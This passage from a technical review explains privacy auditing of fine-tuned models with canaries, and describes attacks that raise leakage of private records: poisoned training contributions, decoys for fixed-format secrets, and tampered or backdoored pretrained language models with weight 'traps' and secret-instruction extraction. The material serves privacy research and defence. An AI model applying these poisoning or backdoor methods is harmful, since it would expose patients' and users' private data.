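| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 42.8% | 56.0% | 59.0% | 50.4% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 44.2% | 49.6% | 52.4% | 39.2% | 28.2% |

An auditor who planted only random tokens in the smallest Qwen model would have missed most of the leakage that new tokens revealed. On Llama, however, new tokens revealed less than random ones. The learning rate may partly explain this, because a higher rate raised the new-token figure for Llama to 54.6%, though it also made the model's predictions somewhat worse.

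In these experiments, the loss covered only the secret token. When it covered the whole passage, as in pretraining, the share of new-token canaries identified in the smallest Qwen model fell from 49.6% to 13.2%. A clinic that computes the loss only on diagnoses should therefore place its canaries in the diagnoses. Otherwise, the audit will test a part of the record that the model is unlikely to memorise.

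Panda and colleagues also audited GPT-2 models with a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of 4. New tokens gave an average lower bound of 0.97, compared with 0.09 for random tokens. To get bounds this high, they had to make the conditions more artificial by putting random text before the secret and making about 100 passes over each canary. The audit found nothing when they made only one pass.

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) looked for canaries that are easy to memorise but still resemble real records. They used Google's Gemma 3 to generate office emails at a high temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. The results range from plausible emails to near-gibberish, depending on the temperature. They then fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with LoRA on the Enron emails and 3,000 of these canaries,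 and held back another 3,000 for comparison.

The strangest emails were the best canaries for membership inference. They usually worked better than completely random tokens, unless the random tokens occurred 30 times. For extraction, where the model had to complete the last 10 of 60 tokens, more natural emails worked better, because a model seldom generates gibberish as its most likely continuation.

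The best canary also depended on how much the model could store. In tests of membership inference on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma, a LoRA of rank 4 memorised fairly natural emails most readily, while ranks 16 and 64 memorised progressively stranger ones best. Full fine-tuning had enough capacity to memorise even random tokens. A clinic that planted random tokens and found little leakage from a low-rank LoRA might therefore wrongly conclude that its notes were safe, when the LoRA had only failed to learn such strange text.

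Mitchell and colleagues also trained the smaller model on data containing each canary once, with so little privacy noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless. Only the high-temperature emails revealed leakage above the team's threshold, a true-positive rate of 75% at a false-positive rate of 25%, equivalent to an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.1. An audit using only the other canaries would have made this training look acceptable.

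Some owners keep the fine-tuned model private and release only synthetic text it generates. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, found that canaries designed for attacks on a model work less well when the attacker sees only this text. To detect fainter traces, Mitchell and colleagues trained a second model on 100,000 synthetic emails and attacked that model instead. They could still identify many canaries and complete some of them, so releasing only synthetic text does not prevent leaks. It still gave considerable protection, since the same attack worked much better on the original model.

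### Optimising canaries through the training process

Instead of designing canaries by hand, an auditor can let a computer search for them. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for image classifiers. They adjusted the pixels of 1,000 canary images to minimise

$$\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{included}} L(w, c) \;-\; \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{left out}} L(w, c),$$

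where $L(w, c)$ is the loss of the trained model $w$ on canary $c$. The model should have a low loss on canaries it has seen and a high loss on those it hasn't. An image that any model classifies correctly is useless, because its loss is low in both cases. The search therefore increases a record's influence, the quantity that matters for membership inference, and not merely the model's confidence.

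Ordinary training uses gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would alter the loss. Boglioni and colleagues needed to know how a small change to each pixel of a training image would alter the result at the end of training. They calculated this quantity, called a metagradient, by tracing the effect back through every training step.

Each round of the search starts with a new random split of the canaries into two halves. The program trains a small classifier on the ordinary images and one half of the canaries, computes the difference in loss between the halves, and shifts every canary's pixels slightly in the direction that increases this difference. The starting weights and the order of the images also change each round, so the canaries can't become suited to one particular run.

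The search uses a small network and no privacy noise, but the canaries also worked on larger networks with differentially private training. The team trained a classifier on public images, then privately fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of 8. The optimised canaries gave an average lower bound of 1.21, compared with 0.69 for random training images and 0.63 for mislabelled ones. With a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of 1, the noise hid most of the signal, and the bounds were 0.12, 0.08 and 0.02 respectively.

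A simpler search, which looks for images that would cause the largest possible update to a stand-in model, did even better on CIFAR-10 but worse on handwritten digits. Neither search carries over directly to language models, because tokens, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts.

### What extreme canaries say about ordinary records

Differential privacy covers every possible record, so an auditor may test a guarantee with even the most unusual canary. But an attack that identifies half of such canaries would not necessarily identify half of the patients, so the test does not measure how exposed patients' own notes are, which is their main concern.

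Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, directly compared canaries with real records. They used 20,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, to measure how well an attack worked on each image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified about 4% of the training images overall, but identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. The most vulnerable images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a ship on land.

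Even the average over the 500 most vulnerable images, 63%, greatly understated the worst case. But the result for 500 deliberately mislabelled canaries was close to that for the single most vulnerable image, and measuring it took only 64 models. Well-chosen canaries can therefore estimate the risk to the most exposed person in a dataset, although they greatly overstate the risk to a typical person.

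This comparison worked because CIFAR-10 contains mislabelled images. No patient's note contains a token that the auditor has just added to the vocabulary, so a new-token canary may leak more than any real note. When Mitchell and colleagues used real Enron emails as canaries, the emails leaked less on average than the best artificial canaries, but a few of the thousands of emails may have been far more exposed.

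Canaries can also understate the risk. A canary that occurs once is a poor measure of the risk to a patient whose phone number appears in ten notes. Canaries can interfere with each other too. Aerni and colleagues point out that if an auditor plants many pictures of boats on land, the model will learn that boats can be on land, which makes memorising each picture less necessary. They recommend canaries that are as independent of each other as possible.

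*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes canaries that are closer to ordinary records, each a passage leading up to an email address or phone number. The training set repeats 800 such details at six different frequencies, making 8,450 examples in total, and another 1,000 details are kept out of training for comparison. A clinic could use this design to estimate how the risk grows for patients whose details recur. It would still be measuring the risk to canaries rather than to its patients, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* warns against treating canary results as privacy guarantees for natural records.

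### Making a model retain chosen facts

An owner can repeat the chosen facts as often as necessary, but exact recall requires a very high probability for every token. For a ten-token code, raising the chance per token from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a correct answer from about 35% to 90%, and 99.9% per token gives 99%. The owner therefore has to train until the loss on these tokens is close to zero, well past the point where a user would say the model knows the subject well. The owner can also concentrate training on the tokens that the model still gets wrong, as Xu and colleagues did in their phone-book experiment.

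A model that can recite a document may still fail to answer questions about it, so developers also train on reworded versions. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) notes that large models easily memorise a small set of documents in full, and compares training on the original text with training on paraphrases. The paraphrases can come from the model in training or from a stronger model, which writes better ones but may already have learned the documents' contents.

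A small test in *User as Engram* (2026) shows that recall can depend heavily on how a prompt is worded. The method stores facts about a user as small changes to a memory module, a separate set of weights attached to the model. With each of four facts stored in one phrasing, the model correctly answered half of the 20 reworded prompts. Prompts usually worked if they ended in the same words as the stored phrasing and usually failed otherwise. Storing the facts in all five test phrasings raised recall to 100%, but this does not show that the model would recall them from a phrasing it had not stored.

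A model that can recall a drug dose from many different prompts is more useful, but if it could recall a phone number the same way, an attacker would no longer need to know the original wording. Paraphrasing whole patient notes to improve a model's medical knowledge could therefore also make the private details in them easier to extract, unless the clinic removes those details first.

Memory modules can leave the original model unchanged, but getting the model to use them is difficult. In *Prometheus Mind* (2026), one component trained to feed stored facts into a frozen model only memorised its training facts, with 100% accuracy on those and 0% on new ones. The design that worked supplied the retrieved fact through the model's attention mechanism.

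*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) combines a frozen model and trained memory modules with a separate store for new facts. The owner can add facts to the store without retraining, and the system uses a fact only if a final check accepts it as relevant. Such a store seems more suitable than repeated fine-tuning for exact figures that change, such as drug doses, because the owner can see what it contains. It still needs access controls if any facts are private.

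### Effects on other records in the same dataset

A model that memorises canaries or drug doses more strongly could also memorise more of the patients' details in the same training set. The only evidence is indirect. *Unmasking the Secret Code* found that including frequent codes led the model to memorise rare ones too. A clinic that plants heavily repeated four-digit canaries among notes with real four-digit patient codes might therefore make the real codes leak more. That experiment used only artificial codes, so the size of any effect on real records is unknown.

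Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the training run that produces the final model, so that the audit covers the model people will use. An owner who worries about side effects, such as lower quality, can instead train a separate copy for the audit, at roughly twice the cost. Panda and colleagues found that new-token canaries raised perplexity on ordinary conversations from 16.1 to 16.7. Mitchell and colleagues found that repeating their strangest emails many times made the model worse at predicting real ones.

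When an owner trains a model to retain facts, the risk to private records depends largely on which data is repeated. If a clinic trains on its whole dataset for 20 epochs so that the model memorises drug doses, the model also sees every patient's note 20 times. If the clinic instead repeats only the dosing guidelines 20 times within a single epoch, the model sees each note once.

The clinic could also train a memory module on the guidelines alone. The module can't store patient details it has never seen, but it doesn't remove any that the main model memorised during fine-tuning on the notes.

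## Experiments with poisoned training data

Suppose a partner hospital supplies some of the notes the clinic uses to fine-tune its model. The hospital can't read the clinic's own notes and takes no part in the training, but it can query the finished model like any other customer. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether someone in this position could choose what they contribute so that the model reveals more about everyone else's records. They found that adding a handful of examples was often enough.

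To measure this, they add a step to their guessing game. Before the challenger trains the model, the attacker supplies some examples to add to the training set. The attacker knows the list of possible targets but not the rest of the training set. The examples don't have to look natural, because the team wanted to measure the worst-case damage from poisoning.

### Targeting one image

In the membership experiments, the attacker has an image, such as a photograph of a ship, and wants to know whether it was in the training set. The attacker adds several copies of the image to the training data, all with the same wrong label, so that the model learns to misclassify the ship. If the correctly labelled original is also in the training set, it partly counteracts the copies. The original therefore influences the model far more than it would without them.

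For one image of a ship in CIFAR-10, models gave the right label at least 99.98% confidence whether or not they had trained on the image, so the attacker couldn't use the confidence to tell which models had. When the training data also included 16 mislabelled copies, confidence in the right label was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models that had trained on the original, and at most 2.4% for models that hadn't. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the model had trained on the original.

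Adding eight copies of each of 250 random CIFAR-10 images raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. To identify half of the members, an attacker would wrongly flag 24% of non-members without poisoning and 0.05% with it. Attacking all 250 images at once lowered the model's accuracy from 92% to 88%, which a developer might notice, but an attack on one image needs only eight examples among about 25,000.

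Poisoning also reduces the computation the attack needs, because the attacker no longer has to train comparison models. With 16 mislabelled copies, applying a single confidence threshold to all images identified 43% of members at the same false-positive rate. Without poisoning, this method did no better than guessing.

### Why well-hidden records lose most

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the attack on the 5% of images that were hardest to identify without poisoning and on the 5% that were easiest. Four mislabelled copies raised the true-positive rate for the hardest images from 0.1% to 43%. The rate for the easiest images was already 73%, and poisoning changed it little.

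The easiest images were mostly outliers, such as a bird with the label "cat". The model can't learn that answer from any other image, so training on the outlier changes its behaviour noticeably. An ordinary picture of a ship has almost no influence, because the model learns the same thing from many similar pictures. The mislabelled copies override what the model learns about that ship from the similar pictures, which makes it an outlier.

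A patient with ordinary back pain is normally hard to identify because hundreds of the clinic's other notes resemble theirs. Someone who contributes training data can remove this protection by adding poisoned records that target the patient. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an audit with typical canaries would then underestimate the patient's risk.

### Exposing a partner's whole dataset

An attacker who supplies much more of the data doesn't need to choose a target. Two hospitals, for example, might train a model together using cryptography that prevents each from seeing the other's records. In a simulation of this arrangement, each party supplied 12,500 images, and the malicious one gave all of its images the same label. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate across the honest party's images rose from 9% to 16%. The attacker could identify half of those images at a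 false-positive rate of 3%, compared with 24% without poisoning.

This gain is much smaller than in the targeted attack, but it affects everyone in the honest party's data. The cryptography doesn't prevent it, because the malicious party follows the protocol and only chooses what data to contribute.

### Inferring a missing field or a secret number

The same method works when the attacker knows most of a record and wants to infer the rest. In an experiment on census data, the attacker knew everything about a person except their stated gender. Without poisoning, querying the model was less accurate than predicting gender from the person's other details. Adding 16 mislabelled copies of the record, covering both possible genders, raised the true-positive rate from 1% to 30% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

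Tramèr and colleagues planted six-digit secrets in about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text and trained small versions of GPT-2 on it. The attacker knew the text that preceded each secret and added 64 copies of that text to the training data, each followed by wrong digits. This made the model confident in the wrong digits, so the true number stood out more when it was in the training data.

In the most successful version, the median number of guesses needed to find a secret fell from 9,018 to 230. With a million possible numbers, these medians correspond to exposures of

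$$\log_2(1{,}000{,}000) - \log_2(9{,}018) \approx 6.8 \text{ bits}, \qquad \log_2(1{,}000{,}000) - \log_2(230) \approx 12.1 \text{ bits}.$$

To get that result, the attacker had to make the 64 additions and also choose the text that came before the secret, as someone might who designs a form or sends the message to which the victim replies. Unusual text, such as computer code, made the secret more exposed. The 64 additions alone raised average exposure from 7.4 to 9.2 bits, which cuts the number of guesses needed to find the secret by a factor of about 3.5. When the attacker also chose the preceding text, average exposure rose to 11.4 bits.

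### Teaching a model to memorise numbers

An attacker can make a model more likely to memorise a secret without knowing the text that precedes it. In *Teach LLMs to Phish*, Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) planted sentences that resembled private messages and contained made-up numbers. A model that trains on enough of these sentences learns to memorise numbers in similar contexts, and then memorises a real one when it later trains on it. This fits the finding in *Unmasking the Secret Code* that frequent codes in the training data lead a model to memorise rare ones too.

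Most of the experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the Enron emails and a 12-digit secret that appeared twice. The attack counted as a success only if the model produced all 12 digits. It never succeeded without planted sentences, but it succeeded about 10% of the time with 50 planted sentences on unrelated everyday topics.

The attack succeeded much more often when the attacker could better guess the text around the secret. When the secret followed a short biography of its owner, planting biographies of Alexander Hamilton raised the success rate to as much as 40%. If the attacker knew the owner's biography exactly, planting 25 sentences worked about two-thirds of the time. The success rate also rose with model size and the number of times the secret appeared.

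When the attacker queried the model, prompts with the biography's name, job and other details changed at random worked better than the exact text. The model had apparently learned to complete many similar texts with the secret, so an attacker who knows only the general form of a record may be able to extract the secret.

These rates are optimistic for an attacker, because the experiments usually allowed an extraction attempt after every training step. A real attacker has to wait for the finished model, which may have forgotten the secret. In one test, the attack still often worked after 400 further training steps on other text but failed after 1,000. Forgetting would not necessarily protect the clinic. With 64 notes per step, as in these experiments, an epoch of 10,000 notes takes about 156 steps, and the model trains on every note again in the last epoch.

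The model also has to be trained on the planted sentences before the secret. If the clinic trains for several epochs, this order holds for every note from the second epoch onwards. However, Panda and colleagues mention a possible weakness, which is that planted sentences that follow a secret could make the model forget it.

### Decoys for secrets in a known format

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates for secrets in a fixed format, such as a social security number on a form. The attacker plants copies of the form with other numbers filled in, and makes training lower the probability the model gives to those numbers. The clinic's own training raises the probability of the true number, which ends up as the only likely one.

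Pushing the model away from a number normally requires control over the training. A participant in federated learning controls its own share of the training, but a contributor who can only supply data has to search for extra text that gives ordinary training on the decoys a similar effect. The table shows the share of 100 secrets that the model gave a probability above 50%, which is high enough for an attacker to get the number within a few attempts.

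| Model | Ordinary training | Training with planted decoys | Federated training with one malicious participant in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2, 82 million parameters | 0% | 54% | 85% |
| GPT-2 Medium, 355 million | 1% | 76% | 100% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, with LoRA | 0% | 100% | 83% |

LoRA therefore gave no protection against this attack, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The models trained for 20 epochs, and the attacker planted about 100 decoys per secret, or 10,000 in all, compared with about 51,000 ordinary training examples for the Llama models. The attacker who could supply only data also needed a model with the same architecture as the victim's to prepare the decoys.

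Al Mamun and colleagues' results don't support their further conclusion that a variant of the attack, which ranks candidate numbers by the shape of the loss around them, defeats differential privacy. The true number ranked first only when the training noise was so small that $\varepsilon$ was infinite, which means there was no privacy guarantee. At $\varepsilon = 10$, it ranked between 51st and 100th.

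### Extracting other users' questions

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an attacker with much less information. A company collects conversations from users and fine-tunes a chatbot on them. The attacker is one of these users, who knows only the subject area, not which model the company uses, and sees only the chatbot's text. The attacker contributes examples that teach the chatbot to respond to a topic by writing a question about it. After fine-tuning, the attacker prompts the chatbot with hundreds of topics and collects the questions it writes, some of which belong to other users.

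The models trained for three epochs, the point at which validation loss was lowest. With 50 planted examples among about 5,000 others, the share of training questions that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84%. With 100 planted examples, the rate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 1.90% to 6.07% on one dataset, but only from 2.31% to 2.77% on another.

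The datasets contained mathematics and programming problems, which tend to resemble each other. The planted questions also came from the same collections as the other users' questions, so the figures may partly reflect the models getting better at imitating those collections. They are therefore less direct evidence of memorisation than the recovery of a random 12-digit number. The setup is more realistic in other respects, because the attacker targets no particular victim and gets only the finished model.

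### Who can write to a private fine-tuning set

All of these attacks require access that an outsider may not have. The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes direct write access to the victim's data as hard to assume, because developers typically fine-tune on strictly curated private records. This is one reason researchers have also studied attacks through downloaded model weights.

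The objection is convincing for a closed archive of notes that the clinic's own doctors wrote. It is weaker for datasets with several contributors:

- **Shared training.** Partners in pooled or federated training can contribute data by design, and in federated training nobody else can inspect it.
- **Staff and hospital data systems.** An employee can write emails or records that later become training data. *SoK: Privacy-aware LLM in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists fabricated clinical records in hospital data streams as a threat to later fine-tuning. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical insider who adds about 250 poisoned images through routine contributions. That insider's aim is to cause wrong diagnoses, not leaks.
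- **User conversations.** A company may train on chats with its own bot, in which users write only their side. Furukawa and Oprea found that poisoning still worked under this restriction, but less well. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reproduced 3.49% of the questions, compared with 8.44% when the attacker wrote both sides.
- **User feedback.** Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a user who can only write prompts and vote on the responses can insert false facts into a model that trains on the votes. A few hundred interactions were enough. They didn't test whether votes can also make a model leak other people's records.
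- **Scraped text.** Anyone can publish a web page that a developer later collects. Panda and colleagues planted 50 sentences at the end of a model's pretraining, followed by 10,000 steps on clean text, and could still extract almost 10% of the secrets it saw afterwards. When they planted the sentences a third of the way through pretraining, the rate was about 30%.

### What the attacker has to know

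Attackers need the most knowledge for membership attacks, because they must have the target record or something close to it. When Tramèr and colleagues gave the attacker only a similar-looking image, the true-positive rate fell by less than a factor of 1.6. For the six-digit secrets, poisoning helped as long as the attacker knew at least the last eight tokens before the number.

A clinic's model might return only a diagnosis, without probabilities. For models that return only labels, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Chameleon*, found that the mislabelled copies from the earlier attack made membership harder to detect. Adding them reduced the true-positive rate of an existing attack that uses only labels from 1.1% to 0%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. With so many copies, the model gave the wrong label whether or not the original was in the data.

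One solution is to adjust the number of mislabelled copies for each record. The attacker trains models without the record and adds copies only until these models start to misclassify it. A model trained on the original will often still classify it correctly, which suggests the record was in the training data. This method raised the true-positive rate to as much as 17.5 times that of earlier label-only attacks. Returning only a diagnosis therefore makes poisoning harder, but it isn't a reliable defence for the clinic.

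### Whether curation would remove the additions

A curator could easily find several copies of one record with a wrong label, but less conspicuous poisoned data can also make membership attacks more successful. *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (2022) reports that adding correctly labelled, natural-looking images to one classifier's training data raised the attack's AUC from 0.578 to 0.870, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 83.7%. Mislabelled images had a stronger effect.

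Removing duplicates wouldn't stop the phishing-style attack, because every planted sentence can be different. Standard tools look for repeated passages of 50 tokens or more, which is far longer than a 12-digit number. Al Mamun and colleagues' decoys may be easier to spot when the attacker can supply only data. The search chooses the extra text for its effect on training rather than its meaning, so the text probably looks odd to a human reader.

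Furukawa and Oprea tried four kinds of automatic filter on 100 planted examples among 5,040 ordinary ones. Five of the ten versions they tested found none of the planted examples. The best found 39%, and nearly two-thirds of the examples it flagged were ordinary. A language model that rated each example for quality and safety found 4%. Even the best filter would have left about 60 planted examples in the data, and in several of their experiments 50 worked about as well as 100.

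## Experiments with tampered pretrained models

A tampered pretrained model can expose the clinic's notes even if the clinic curates its training data. Suppose the clinic fine-tunes only on notes that its own doctors wrote, but downloads the model from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish one. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that the site hosted around 2.1 million models in January 2026. The publisher could have altered the model's weights so that fine-tuning makes the notes much easier for the publisher to detect or recover.

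The attacker can change the weights of a legitimate model and publish the result, rather than train one from scratch. Unlike a data poisoner, this attacker needs no access to the victim's data.

### What each attack reveals and requires

Some of these attacks reveal only whether a record was in the training set (membership inference). *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok et al., 2024) made membership inference more reliable for records the attacker already holds. *PreCurious* (Liu, Cao et al., 2024) and *Forget to Flourish* (Rashid, Liu et al., 2024) did the same and also tried to extract text.

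Other tampered models let an attacker recover text they have never seen. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, built models that store whole training examples in particular weights. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, built models that reveal the questions in the victim's training data to anyone who knows a secret instruction.

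| Attack | What it reveals | What the attacker needs beforehand | Access to the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Whether chosen records were in the data | The chosen records and some similar text | Queries that return probabilities |
| Liu and colleagues | Membership and some text | A dataset similar to the victim's | Queries that return probabilities |
| Rashid and colleagues | Membership, or the rest of a record | The records, or how they begin | Queries that return probabilities for membership, text for extraction |
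| Feng and Tramèr | Whole examples | A rough idea of the data | Mostly the weights themselves |
| Zhang and colleagues | Users' questions | A list of common opening words | Queries that return only text |

### Making chosen records stand out

A low loss on a note is only weak evidence that it was in the training data, because fine-tuning lowers the loss on similar notes too. Suppose a typical note has a loss of 3 bits per token before fine-tuning, and afterwards a loss of 2 if it was in the training data or 2.4 if it wasn't. Some notes are easier to predict than others, and this variation can easily hide a difference of 0.4 bits per token.

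Wen and colleagues widened the gap by giving the target records an unusual loss before the victim started training. They raised the loss for CLIP, a model that links images with text. If a record's loss starts at 10, training brings it down to an ordinary level when the record is in the victim's dataset, but otherwise the loss stays high.

This worked less well for language models, possibly because it is hard to raise their loss as much. The team therefore did the opposite and trained the language models to memorise the target records before release. Fine-tuning then reinforces the model's memory of the target records in the victim's dataset, while the model gradually forgets the others.

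Planting extra copies of a record in the victim's dataset doesn't help an attacker work out whether the victim's own data included that record. Tampering with the pretrained model is different because the attacker's training ends before the victim's begins, so only the victim's own copy can reinforce the model's memory of the record.

The table shows the share of members that the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 1%. For the language models, the team planted invented or publicly available personal details in ordinary text.

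| Victim's data | Model | Ordinary start | Tampered start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from ImageNet | CLIP | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| Wikipedia text with simple contact details | GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| Wikipedia text with more complex personal details | GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Clinical notes with invented patients | ClinicalBERT | 2.4% | 93.3% |

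The clinical result is the most striking, because ordinary fine-tuning had left almost no sign of membership. But it comes from a small model that fills in missing words rather than writing text. The records were short artificial sentences linking a made-up name to a rare disease, and the experiments repeated each planted record ten times. There were only 150 records, so a 1% false-positive rate allows at most one or two false alarms, and the exact figure is uncertain even when averaged over five runs.

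The attacker had also trained the tampered model on text from the same source as the victim's data. Before fine-tuning, the tampered model's loss on new clinical text was 1.42, compared with 5.01 for the ordinary model. So the two models differed in how well they predicted new clinical text, as well as in their memory of the target records.

The attack worked after as many as 20,000 steps of fine-tuning. It also exposed people the attacker hadn't targeted, with a true-positive rate of about 66% for other records of the same kind as the complex personal details. It was much less effective when the victim trained fewer weights. The rate for the targeted records fell from 87.4% to 32.6% with LoRA, and to 4.9% with a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing each of the model's weights in 4 bits. LoRA changes the model less, so members and non-members are harder to tell apart.

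Rashid and colleagues tried the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using ordinary news abstracts without the tenfold repetition. At a 1% false-positive rate it identified 9.6% of members, hardly more than the 8.2% identified by the same kind of attack without tampering. The loss stayed low for both members and non-members, so the larger model had apparently not forgotten the records that the victim didn't have. Rashid and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and may have tuned it less carefully, but their result is a reason not to expect anything close to 93% on a large modern model.

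### Choosing how close the model starts to memorisation

Liu and colleagues show that an attacker who doesn't know which records to target may need only data of the same kind, such as another hospital's notes. A model that is new to medical text spends its first epochs learning general patterns. If the attacker has already trained it on those patterns, it starts memorising details of individual notes almost as soon as the clinic begins fine-tuning.

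This advanced start works well against a victim who trains for a fixed number of epochs. It is less useful against one who stops at a certain performance, because an advanced model reaches it quickly. For that victim, Liu and colleagues use a model made worse at the task. It needs more epochs to reach the same performance, so it trains on every note more times. The same thing happened by accident in the experiments with twenty random numbers among ordinary files.

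Models usually come with instructions for fine-tuning, so the publisher can also recommend a stopping rule that suits the attack. Liu and colleagues assume that the victim follows this advice. In one version, the victim also uses the training method that the instructions recommend.

Most tests of the advanced tampered model used GPT-2. The table shows the share of fine-tuning records correctly identified as members at a 1% false-positive rate, first when fine-tuning started from an ordinary pretrained model and then when it started from a tampered one.

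| What the victim trained | Enron emails | Medical text | Financial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small adapter layers | 8.5% → 16.2% | 11.5% → 92.3% | 16.6% → 96.9% |
| LoRA | 3.1% → 17.4% | 26.6% → 52.7% | 36.7% → 98.0% |
| All weights | 14.2% → 30.2% | 90.2% → 100% | 66.5% → 100% |

Adapters and LoRA lost much of their usual advantage in protecting records when the pretrained model had been tampered with. That advantage comes partly from how slowly a small set of new weights learns the subject, and a tampered model has already learned it before fine-tuning.

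These conditions favoured the attacker. The attacker's dataset had the same source and size as the victim's, and the victim trained for 20 epochs. The attack also depended on comparing the fine-tuned model's loss on each record with that of a second model, and the tampered starting model worked well as the second model. Without this comparison, even the strongest version of the advanced start raised the AUC on the emails only from 0.550 to 0.556.

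A de-identified dataset can be even more useful to an attacker. If a clinic publishes its notes with the names masked and later fine-tunes a model on the originals, the attacker can use nearly the same text to tamper with the pretrained model beforehand. In a test on the Enron emails, this made three email addresses extractable even though the victim fine-tuned the model with strict differential privacy.

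Rashid and colleagues tamper with a pretrained model to target particular records. Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it to give a high loss to garbled versions of those records, while limiting the damage to its general ability. When the victim later trains it on the real records, the model overfits them more than it otherwise would. The attack reverses a technique that developers sometimes use, in which they train on slightly garbled copies of their data to discourage the model from fixing on the exact wording.

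To extract records, the attacker uses knowledge of how a record begins and trains the model against false continuations. Al Mamun and colleagues' decoys use the same principle. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The extraction tests covered 500 records from each dataset, and the attacker knew the first fifth of each record.

| Test | Ordinary start | Tampered start |
|---|---|---|
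| Members identified at 1% false positives, news abstracts | 8.2% | 24.0% |
| Members identified at 1% false positives, personal details | 19.2% | 61.6% |
| Records extracted, news abstracts | 93 | 177 |
| Records extracted, personal details | 8 | 32 |
| Records extracted with LoRA, news abstracts | 6 | 18 |
| Records extracted with LoRA, personal details | 0 | 5 |

The first four rows are for full fine-tuning. LoRA reduced extraction so much that a tampered model fine-tuned with LoRA leaked less than an ordinary model with full fine-tuning. The attacker's prior knowledge also mattered a lot. An attacker who had the first half of each record recovered 326 news abstracts and 72 records of personal details from the fully fine-tuned model.

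### Weights that trap whole records

All of these attacks make leakage more likely, but none guarantees that the model will reveal a particular note. Feng and Tramèr's data traps instead store examples in the weights so directly that the attacker can calculate them afterwards.

A trap relies on a simple property of neural networks. Consider one unit in the network, which receives a list of numbers $x$ representing part of the input. Its output is

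$$h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b),$$

where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a single weight called the bias. When the unit is active, the gradients of the loss $L$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}.$$

The gradient for the weights is therefore the input multiplied by a single number, and the gradient for the bias is that number. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input. Suppose the input is (2, 5) and the number is 3. The gradients are then (6, 15) and 3, and dividing (6, 15) by 3 gives (2, 5).

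In basic gradient descent, each update changes the weights in proportion to their gradients. The attacker chose the unit's original weights, so they can subtract these from the final weights to recover the input if only one example has changed the unit. In ordinary training, thousands of examples change each unit, so the difference combines their inputs.

The attacker therefore sets the unit so that very few examples activate it and the first update switches it off. A unit whose output is zero has a gradient of zero, so no later example changes it. Feng and Tramèr compare this to a latch in computer memory, which holds its value once set.

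The trap closes only if the gradient has the right sign, which depends on the model getting the trapped example wrong. The unit's strong signal makes the model's answer on that example almost random, so with 50 possible answers the trap fails to close about once in 50 times. A trap that stays open collects a mixture of examples and can disrupt the rest of the training.

Traps for text need a more complex arrangement, because a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, processes each token separately. Single traps would catch one word from each of many different notes. Feng and Tramèr grouped the traps so that each one covers a position in the text and the whole group responds to the same example. They tested this by fine-tuning BERT, an older Google model, to sort questions into categories. They recovered several questions almost word for word, with a few stray tokens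 at the end of the shorter ones. With a similar model for images, they recovered recognisable photographs.

This attack has much narrower uses than its precision might suggest:

- **Training method.** The victim has to update all of the weights. Feng and Tramèr didn't test LoRA.
- **Task.** They tested only models that choose from a list of answers, and they kept the number of traps below the number of possible answers to avoid disrupting training. A clinic whose model chooses among 50 diagnoses would therefore lose at most a few dozen of its 10,000 notes.
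- **Accuracy.** The traps took up part of the model and made it less accurate. The published results also leave out training runs in which the model stopped working properly, on the assumption that a victim would notice and try again.
- **Access.** The attacker has to read the final weights. With queries alone, Feng and Tramèr recovered an image from a simple classifier in fewer than 10,000 queries, but this required sending the model arbitrary lists of numbers. A chatbot that accepts only text doesn't allow that.

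An attacker who has tampered with a pretrained model can find out whether a particular record was used in fine-tuning just by querying the fine-tuned model. The attacker builds in a unit that responds only to that record, then checks whether fine-tuning changed the model's answer on it. This test was always correct after ordinary training, and with differentially private training it leaked nearly as much information as the privacy budget allows.

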